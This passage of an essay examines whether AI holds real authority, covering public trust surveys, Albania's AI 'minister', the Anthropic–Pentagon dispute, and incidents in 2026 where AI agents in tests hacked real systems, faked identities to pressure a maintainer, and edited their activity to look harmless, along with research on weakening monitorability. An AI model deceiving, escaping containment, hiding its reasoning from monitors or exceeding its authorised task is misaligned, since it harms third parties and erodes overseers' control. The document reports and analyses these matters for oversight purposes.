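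The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has repeatedly asked about AI and government in its Global Dialogues, online surveys of about 1,000 people a round. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* reports that across three rounds in 2025, 38% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. In the ninth round, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, 36.6% agreed with a similar statement about elected representatives. That is an average of 16 people per country, all of them online, so the surveys are weak evidence about any one country.

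A more striking figure from the same project is that 58% trust AI over politicians, but published accounts disagree about what the 58% said:

| Where the figure appears | What 58% of people said |
|---|---|
| Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* | They trust their chatbot to act in their best interests (28% said so of elected officials) |
| Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* | They trust chatbots more than their elected representatives |
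| Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* | AI could make better decisions for them than local elected representatives |

These are different claims. If 58% trust their chatbot and 28% trust elected officials, at least 30% trust the chatbot but not the officials, and the rest of the 58% may trust both. The figure in the third version is also 20 points higher than the project's own result for nearly the same question about government representatives.

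All three versions suggest that many people think well of chatbots and badly of politicians. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that only family doctors and public research institutions scored higher for trust than chatbots, while faith and community leaders scored lower. The Collective Intelligence Project also reports that 55% trust chatbots but only about 34% trust the companies that make them, even though those companies decide how the chatbots behave.

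On the project's closest question to one about authority, only 28% agreed that an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. A larger share expect AI to decide better, which suggests that some people implicitly accept Estlund's distinction. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that participants in another round were willing to let AI agents act for them as long as they kept control and could correct mistakes.

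A commercial poll from May 2026 is less favourable to AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories, after adjusting for how well people know them. Trust in AI was falling even as more people used it. This is consistent with the Global Dialogues, because Morning Consult asks about brands and industries, and people seem to distrust the companies that make AI more than AI itself.

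### Experiments with human, automated and mixed decisions

People who dislike politicians in general may still want a politician to make a particular decision. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested this in an experiment with 572 people, published in 2020. They described European Union decisions being made by politicians alone, by an AI system alone, or by both together.

Participants thought citizens had the most say when politicians decided alone. But they rated a mix of politicians and AI as highly as politicians alone for the quality of its process and results. They tended to see decisions by AI alone as illegitimate.

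*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, found that Americans considered proceedings before a human judge fairer than the same proceedings before an AI judge. The gap shrank when the AI gave the parties a hearing and explained its decision in a way they could understand. People's doubts seemed to come mainly from beliefs about how accurate and thorough the AI would be, so the doubts might fade if AI judges built up a good record.

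The result for mixed decisions is only partly reassuring, because participants were judging a description in which politicians really took part. If officials approved the AI's decisions without reading them, as Niu fears, the public might still rate the arrangement just as highly because the decisions carried a human's name.

Having a say also seems to affect trust in real governments. In a 2024 OECD survey quoted by Tech and Social Cohesion, 69% of people who felt they had a say in what their government did reported high or moderately high trust in it, compared with 22% of those who felt they had no say. People who trust their government may be more likely to feel they have a say, so the survey can't show which causes which. But it gives some reason to doubt that an efficient AI could win people's trust by results alone.

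### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. The Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported that it would oversee public procurement and make tenders "100 percent free from corruption". A week later Diella appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress. Its message included "I am not here to replace people, but to help them", according to AFP's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'* (2026).

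Diella had begun that January as a chatbot on the government's website for public services. Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was technically still a chatbot. An IT expert she interviewed saw no public evidence that it made decisions independently. The actor Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the government used, sued for €1 million, saying she had agreed only to the original chatbot. The government denied misusing her likeness.

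In December 2025, a court put senior officials at the agency that runs Diella, Albania's AI minister, under precautionary measures that included house arrest. Prosecutors accuse officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The investigation was still going on in August 2026, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Even when software makes the decisions, the people who configure it or choose its data can still be bribed.

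Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that dealt with the virtual minister. They argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister a responsibility with no basis in law. On 8 October 2026 the court rejected the request by a majority. But it also said that using AI cannot "create, expand, transfer or replace" public powers, as Albanian Daily News put it in *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026).

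The government won the case on grounds that left Diella with no claim to office, as the full announcement printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) shows. The court found that the decrees had a legal effect on the prime minister personally but created no new powers or bodies. It therefore had no general rule to review and no real office-holder whose appointment it could examine.

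The court published its reasoning on 9 November. It described Diella, the virtual minister, as a program without legal capacity or rights, and said the rules on who may become a minister did not apply to it, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). The court also said Diella was not a ministry, because it had no organisation, property or legal responsibility. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

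Later that month Rama presented a new procurement system that would give Diella more work. It would assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, and would oversee the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids. Humans would still make the decisions, according to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, from the government's Media and Information Agency. A second assistant, Gjoni, is to join Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

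Diella has had the title of minister without a minister's powers. If the new system writes the specifications and scores the bids, it might largely determine who wins a contract, even without a title. Whether Diella has gained real influence will be clearer when an official wants to reject its assessment of a bid and has to explain why.

### Advice, decisions and obedience at a cost

If a woman asks a chatbot whether she qualifies for a benefit and believes its answer, she has trusted its advice. If an AI system at the benefits office then refuses her claim and she doesn't appeal, she has accepted its decision, though perhaps only because appealing is tiresome. If the system tells her to repay £500 and she pays, although she thinks the ruling is wrong and could ignore it without penalty, she has obeyed it at her own expense.

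The surveys mostly measure trust, and the moral-advice experiments described earlier measure influence. In the experiments on legitimacy, participants rate decisions that don't require them to give anything up. None of this evidence shows how many people would pay the £500.

In a small 2013 experiment at the University of Manitoba in Canada, Derek Cormier and colleagues had people rename computer files by hand, in ever larger batches, for up to 80 minutes. Either a human or a small humanoid robot supervised them and urged them on when they protested. Twelve of the 14 people with the human supervisor continued to the end, compared with six of the 13 with the robot. But all of them knew they were in a university study, so those who obeyed the robot may really have been obeying the university.

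A randomised experiment with real money would measure more directly whether people obey a ruling that costs them. Participants would each earn £50 and then have a dispute with another participant over how to divide it. They would first privately write down what they thought was fair. Each would then receive the same ruling to hand over £20, and the researchers would vary only who had issued it: an AI, a human arbitrator, or a human who had approved the AI's ruling. A fourth group would receive the AI's ruling as advice. Participants could keep the money without penalty and without the other person finding out.

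The important results would come from people who thought the ruling was wrong. If they paid more often when the AI issued a ruling than when it gave advice, they would be treating the AI as an authority to some extent. The researchers would need about 390 such people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 60% paying.

They could then tell some participants that the organisers had withdrawn the AI's right to settle disputes, but still show them its ruling. Anyone who still paid because the AI had told them to would be obeying the AI itself, while those who stopped would have been obeying the organisers all along.

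## What disputes between governments and AI companies show about who is in command

Disputes between governments and AI companies are better evidence of who obeys whom than surveys or thought experiments. The most revealing dispute so far is between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Federal courts ruled on it repeatedly in 2026, and the court papers describe private emails and a closed meeting.

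### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software chooses and attacks targets by itself. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She noted that these terms were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them.

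In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two bans, which concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the bans.

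Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

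In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within about a week the Treasury had removed Claude from its systems, and several other agencies had cut off access.

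### Two designations, two courts

Congress created the supply-chain-risk label to exclude suppliers that someone might use to sabotage government computers. No American company had received it before Anthropic, according to the March court ruling reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. The Pentagon applied the label to Anthropic twice, under separate laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit appeals court. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

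| | Designation under a 2010 defence law | Designation under a 2018 procurement law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal trial court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early decision | Judge suspended the designation on 26 March | Judges refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Later ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |

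In the California case, the government's justification came down to a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the military had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. By August its lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque.

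The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said in the press. Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond before they acted.

The ruling did not end the exclusion, because the designation under the 2018 law was still in force. A week later Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

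The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Anthropic trains some restrictions into the model before delivering it, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute had also arisen over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation then under way overseas. Katsas found that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed, and he did not need to find that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. In his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for what it said about AI regulation.

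Lin's account makes both incidents look minor. She described one case in which Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The government also said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, in a comment to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but nobody disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. Still, a reassurance afterwards is not much use to a commander, who needs to know before an operation starts whether the software will do its job.

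A contractual limit can be enforced only after a breach, while a trained one can prevent the breach. Suppose the Pentagon ordered Claude to choose targets without human approval. If only the contract forbade this, Claude might do it, and Anthropic could sue if it found out. If Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse, the operation could fail immediately. Lin's findings about the terms suggest that the Pentagon had little to fear from the contract, while Katsas was also concerned with the training.

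On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision, although Congress's own words describe the threats Congress had in mind. The full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to rehear this one too.

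The dispute is therefore unresolved, but both sides are asking judges to settle it. Anthropic sued instead of threatening to switch Claude off or telling its staff to ignore the order, which suggests it accepts that the state's courts have the last word.

### Overruling a private veto

The Pentagon's case rests on the principle Luckey defended, that elected leaders should control the military. If Americans want to ban autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, Congress can pass a law.

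Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting shows why the Pentagon feared a company's ban. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call the company "in real time" to seek an exception to one of the two bans. If enemy drones attacked an American ship faster than its crew could approve each shot, the captain might want Claude to direct the return fire. If that required an exception, the ship's safety would depend on whether someone at Anthropic answered the phone and agreed.

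Joel Thayer, a lawyer at a think tank allied with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agrees with Lin that officials can't escape review by judges just by invoking national security. He also thinks a company may criticise the Pentagon and decline its business. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Thompson makes the same point more forcefully, arguing that a state must overrule any company that controls a decisive weapon.

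But a supplier's terms become a veto only if the customer can't buy from anyone else. The Pentagon had been using Claude under these bans, and it could have let the agreement lapse and bought from another company. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The captain in the example needs software without the restriction, and the Pentagon can get it for her without punishing the company that declined to provide it.

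### Punishing a supplier for what it said

The main evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic is that it went beyond ending the military's use of Claude, with measures that would not make military operations safer. The judge noted in the March ruling that Trump's order would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Under Hegseth's announcement, a company that used Claude for customer service could not be a defence contractor.

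The government's lawyers defended a much narrower restriction than the one Hegseth had announced. They told the California court that the designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Officials also kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." That message is hard to reconcile with a belief that the company might sabotage the army.

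Each reading seems right about a different measure. Anthropic's refusal of the "all lawful uses" clause explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude for its own systems, a decision the D.C. Circuit upheld. That refusal does not explain the attempt to cut Anthropic off from companies that happened to sell to the military. The public statements fit Lin's explanation better, since Trump attacked Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance and betrayal".

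A law gave the Pentagon authority to exclude suppliers from its systems, if the D.C. Circuit is right about what the law covers. Hegseth's announcement to contractors, by contrast, was an exercise of power, because it could frighten away Anthropic's customers even if no law supported it. A company that saw this might accept the Pentagon's next demand before finding out whether it was legal. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling also leaves contractors less certain about what might get them excluded.

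Whichever reading is right, the government could do much more damage to Anthropic than Anthropic could do to the government. That counts against the claim that AI companies already rival the American state, but it gives much less assurance that anyone can restrain that state. By Lin's account, a president used the government to make an example of a critic, and the company needed a court to protect it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the danger in 2026 was despotism, in which the state is too strong for society to restrain.

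### How far the Pentagon could do without Claude

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. If every large AI company had insisted on the same two bans, Hegseth's threat to go elsewhere would have been empty. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, as did a group of Catholic moral theologians.

Moving to a new supplier still took time. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its departments until 1 September, 180 days, to remove Anthropic's products. Until then, parts of the armed forces could keep using software from a company that the Pentagon had called an unacceptable threat. Trump also threatened criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the transition, which suggests that the government expected to need its cooperation.

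The government was even less willing to do without Anthropic's newest technology. On 7 April Anthropic announced a project to defend important software using Mythos, a new model that is exceptionally good at hacking. Ten days later Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. News reports cited in the California ruling indicated that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Mythos around then. Lin's March injunction may have made it easier for agencies to use Anthropic's models again, but it did not require them to use Mythos.

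The government could drop Claude more easily than it could ignore Mythos. Suppose, for example, that an AI model does work worth $100 million a month to the Pentagon, and the Pentagon can immediately replace it with the next-best model.

| How well the replacement does the work (illustrative) | Monthly loss from switching | Loss over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 95% as well | $5 million | $60 million |
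| 60% as well | $40 million | $480 million |
| 20% as well | $80 million | $960 million |

If the replacement is nearly as good, the Pentagon loses little by switching suppliers over a principle, or even out of anger. The worse the replacement, the more the supplier can insist on before the Pentagon would rather go without it. A very capable company would therefore have little of this bargaining power if its rivals were equally capable.

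### The White House commitments

On 29 September, four days after Anthropic lost in the appeals court, Amodei signed an agreement with Trump at the White House. The other signatories came from Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Each company agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The companies were already taking, or had promised, some of these steps.

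Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), "almost like a constitution". Courts can usually enforce a constitution, but this agreement included no enforcement mechanism, as Duball points out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it and said he would soon name someone to oversee it.

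In the Pentagon dispute, the government demanded obedience and a company resisted. In this case, the companies' leaders had asked for legislation and a slower pace earlier that month, and the government did not want to give orders. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and said the race with China would have no second place. A government that believes it is in such a race has a strong reason to leave its own companies alone.

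Trump also gave a practical reason for relying on the companies. He told reporters that the models are so complex that "it's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." If he is right, the government has the legal power to regulate AI companies but lacks the capacity to inspect their models. It could hire experts, as the French court did in the Yahoo case, but it would have to compete with the companies for those experts.

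For now, the companies largely decide for themselves which models are safe enough to release in the United States. The day before the signing, OpenAI itself decided to halt the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Internal checks do not always work so well. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before its agents hacked Hugging Face.

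In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but thinks it leaves important questions open. Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks.

Congress could take the decision away from the companies. Members have proposed laws that would let the government block dangerous models, but none had passed by early December 2026, and Trump opposes federal legislation. In Bodin's terms, the companies hold this power on loan, since Congress could take it back by passing a law. But if Congress never manages to do so, the power starts to look like the companies' own.

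Courts can act without waiting for Congress. A class action in California accuses OpenAI of breaking an existing computer-crime law through the Hugging Face hack. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot use its agents' autonomy as a defense. If they win, AI companies will have a financial reason to control their agents even if nobody enforces the White House commitments.

### Europe's investigations

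The European Union already has the kind of law that Congress has not passed. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate the most widely used type of AI model, restrict its sale and fine its maker. The first serious test of these powers concerns agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that left their test environments and hacked other organisations. In October a Commission office asked both companies for more information, and the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, according to the Chinese business news report *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (Yicai, 2026).

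Both companies replied, and the Commission was still assessing their answers on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). By replying, they accepted at least that the Commission may ask questions, though they may not accept that it can punish them. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers this conduct, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Some argue that the Act's research exemption applies because the agents escaped during tests.

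The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales. A company that sold €40 billion of AI a year could owe €1.2 billion, which would hurt, but it might treat the fine as a cost of doing business. Ordering a model's withdrawal from Europe would be far stronger, but also far more expensive for Europeans. If the Commission barred both companies' best models, European hospitals and software firms could still turn to Google, which is also American, or to downloadable models.

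The Commission is in a weaker position than the Pentagon, because both companies are American and the US government might retaliate against Europe on their behalf. But the companies want European customers, so the Commission can pressure them, as France did with Yahoo.

### The disputes compared

| Dispute | What the government wanted | What it used | Who had given way by early December 2026 | Whether it could replace the supplier |
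|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Claude for all lawful uses | Exclusion from military systems | Neither side, and the Pentagon bought from others | Yes, over about six months |
| Trump administration and Anthropic | No dealings with Anthropic by agencies or military contractors | A presidential order and an announcement by Hegseth | The government in part, after losing in California | Mostly, but agencies still wanted Mythos |
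| White House and six companies | Safer AI without new laws | A voluntary agreement | Nobody had to | It did not try |
| European Commission, OpenAI and Anthropic | An explanation of the hacking incidents | Requests for information, with fines possible later | The companies answered the requests | Partly, with other foreign models |

No company in the table told a government that it had no right to give orders. Anthropic came closest, but its refusal was only about what it would sell. By the tests set out earlier, governments still have the recognised right to decide, and the Pentagon could replace its supplier. It is less certain that governments can enforce their decisions, because neither the American government nor the Commission has yet forced a leading AI company to change a model.

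Any large customer can refuse to buy from a company, but only a state can lawfully compel a company to supply it. Hegseth threatened to use that power against Anthropic by invoking the Defense Production Act, but he never did. Invoking it would have tested the government's command over the company, because Anthropic would have had to either hand over a version of Claude without the restrictions or defy a direct legal order. The Pentagon chose the easier course of refusing to buy from Anthropic because it had other suppliers.

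### If the supplier were years ahead

These disputes can't show what would happen if one company's AI were several years ahead, because the Pentagon would then have no comparable supplier to switch to. If Anthropic had had that lead, Hegseth would have had to accept its two bans, go without the best AI, or compel the company to provide it.

He would probably have tried compulsion, and it might have worked. Soldiers could seize the computers that hold the model, and the Pentagon could run its copy without asking anyone. But if Anthropic had trained the model to refuse certain orders, the Pentagon would need people to retrain it. Anthropic's engineers could resign, and the employees of OpenAI and Google who supported Anthropic in court might not want to replace them. The seized copy would also fall behind while the government looked for staff to build its successor.

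If a government that seized an AI system needed the company's engineers to retrain it and build the next model, the engineers would have some of the leverage that soldiers and oil workers have had over rulers. They would lose it if AI could do their work. The government could then order the system to retrain itself and build the next model without the engineers' consent. The company's leaders could do the same before a seizure, and would have little reason to fear a walkout. If the system could be made to obey, whoever managed that first would have a large advantage.

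## Whether people keep control of the AI systems that governments rely on

A government that seizes an AI system from its maker must still keep it under control, as must a ministry that buys one. The usual reason for confidence is that an AI has no office, property or army of its own. It runs on computers that somebody owns, and the people who operate it can correct it, replace it or switch it off, so any authority it has is lent, like that of Bodin's regent.

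Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI agent approve claims and send out the money, and the agent starts paying people who don't exist. The agency is still in control if its staff notice the payments, can stop them before much money is gone, and can keep paying real claimants without the agent. Being able to switch the agent off does little good if any of these conditions fails.

### Whether operators notice

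In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, caught serious misconduct in one of its own tests. It had given AI agents the task of hacking a simulated network to retrieve a protected piece of data. To see how much the models could do, it gave them internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking.

Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes an agent using Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model that researched the maintainers of a real software project, invented online identities, and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone.

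AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond the task in ten runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had no dedicated system for watching the exercise live. Its security team saw unusual data leaving the network on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Similar traffic might not look unusual at a busy ministry, which sends out data all day.

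People took much longer to notice some other incidents.

| What happened | When | When someone found out | Who found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 targeted a software project during AISI's test | July 2026 | 28 July 2026 | AISI's security team |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system during a test | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic |
| An OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system | June 2026 | August 2026 | OpenAI |
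| Agents apparently from OpenAI tried to hack a US Department of Education website | June 2026 | September 2026 | Outside researchers |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains the seven-month delay. In July the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had entered real systems. The search missed a batch of records containing a fourth case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

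Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. The review found no other case as bad. At ten minutes per record, a person would need more than 750 working years to do the same review, so the company had little choice but to use AI to check AI.

OpenAI's agents also visited American government websites without the company's knowledge, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026). OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that the agents had collected public information from two websites of the financial regulator, the SEC, and from the Census Bureau. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the company found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials or reached private data.

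Outside researchers also found that AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a Department of Education website on 17 June, including a crude hacking attempt that failed (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, 2026). The agents seem to have been answering a test question about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils who reported racial bullying. The department said it saw no effect on its systems. Its officials could have blocked the requests, but they could not have switched the agents off because they ran on someone else's computers.

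Governments in this position depend on the company to tell them what happened. According to Görgen, OpenAI learned of the Australian intrusion in August but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Six days later, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for disclosing misconduct by its models, with six reports. Görgen writes that the Australian case was not among the incidents it listed.

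### Why noticing is getting harder

Because people can't review everything agents do, companies often have one language model monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes out as it works, or both, and can block an action before it does harm. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for AISI that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. They are also getting better at controlling what their written reasoning reveals when testers ask them to do so.

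These findings make a clean record weaker evidence of good conduct than it used to be. They show what models can do in tests, so they don't prove that the models now used in government offices hide anything.

Asking a model about its intentions may not help much either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put Mythos 5 back into simulated versions of the July exercise. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested.

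A model can become safer and harder to monitor at the same time, as Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) points out about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The combined effect depends on both rates:

misconduct nobody sees = number of tasks × share with misconduct × share of misconduct that monitors miss

Suppose a government gives an AI system a million tasks a month and then replaces the system's model with a new one. The old model misbehaves in one task in 1,000 and monitors catch 95% of these cases, so they catch 950 and miss 50. The new model misbehaves in one task in 5,000, but monitors catch 60% of these cases, so they catch 120 and miss 80. Officials therefore know about 87% fewer cases, even though the number missed has risen by 60%.

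AI companies responded to the incidents of summer 2026 by containing their systems more tightly. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that this is not enough, because the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind the systems' capabilities. Containment also works better in testing than in a government ministry, because an agent that pays benefits needs access to the bank.

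### Acting in time and doing without the system

OpenAI showed in September 2026 that a company can stop a model it has doubts about. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after alignment tests. Reuters reported that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. All three conditions held: OpenAI found the problem, no customer relied on the model yet, and the company had older models to sell in the meantime. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

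Stopping a system already in use is harder. AISI's one-hour response was fast enough to deal with an agent trying to win over a person, but Rozenshtein's imagined counterattack on another country's air defences was over in three minutes. Where people can't react that quickly, they can still set limits beforehand. If the benefits agency's payment software let the agent send no more than £20,000 a day to newly opened accounts, and staff took five days to notice a fraud, the agency could lose at most £100,000 through those accounts. An army would find it harder to set such a limit, because a cap on how many missiles a system may shoot down could get people killed.

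The agency might also be unable to manage without its agent. Suppose the agent decides 40,000 claims a month, and the remaining staff could decide 4,000 by hand. If the agency switched the agent off for three months to find a replacement, 108,000 claims would pile up. If the agency then discovered that the agent wrongly refuses 200 people a month, it would probably leave the agent running, because the delays would hurt far more people than the errors do. The more the agency depends on the agent, the worse the agent's misconduct has to be before switching it off makes sense.

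### Why misconduct is far from a claim to rule

The agents in these incidents were trying to finish a task, and none is known to have aimed to govern anyone. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried. He points out that agents from several developers repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised, and that the companies still can't prevent this even though they have billions of dollars at stake.

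Both can be right. AISI's staff gave the agents internet access, and some of their instructions were misconfigured, but agents also exceeded their instructions in runs where they could have finished the task as intended. That is a good reason not to let such agents do important work unsupervised, but it isn't evidence that they seek power.

To become a rival authority, an AI would need aims that outlast its task, resources that others cannot easily take away, and people who comply with it. The agents in AISI's test lost their computing power when staff ended the run. Some left behind accounts and materials that later agents could have reused, a small step towards lasting resources. But when Mythos 5 pressed a maintainer to approve its code, the maintainer refused. Even if the maintainer had agreed, the agent would have gained only the power a fraudster has over his victims, who have not accepted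 his authority.

A government could supply what these agents lacked. If an agent ran a ministry's purchasing for ten years, it would have a lasting aim, a budget, and officials used to carrying out its instructions. The ministry could in principle take these back, but the agent's misconduct could look like ordinary work, and officials might go along with it out of habit.

### An AI that obeys the wrong people

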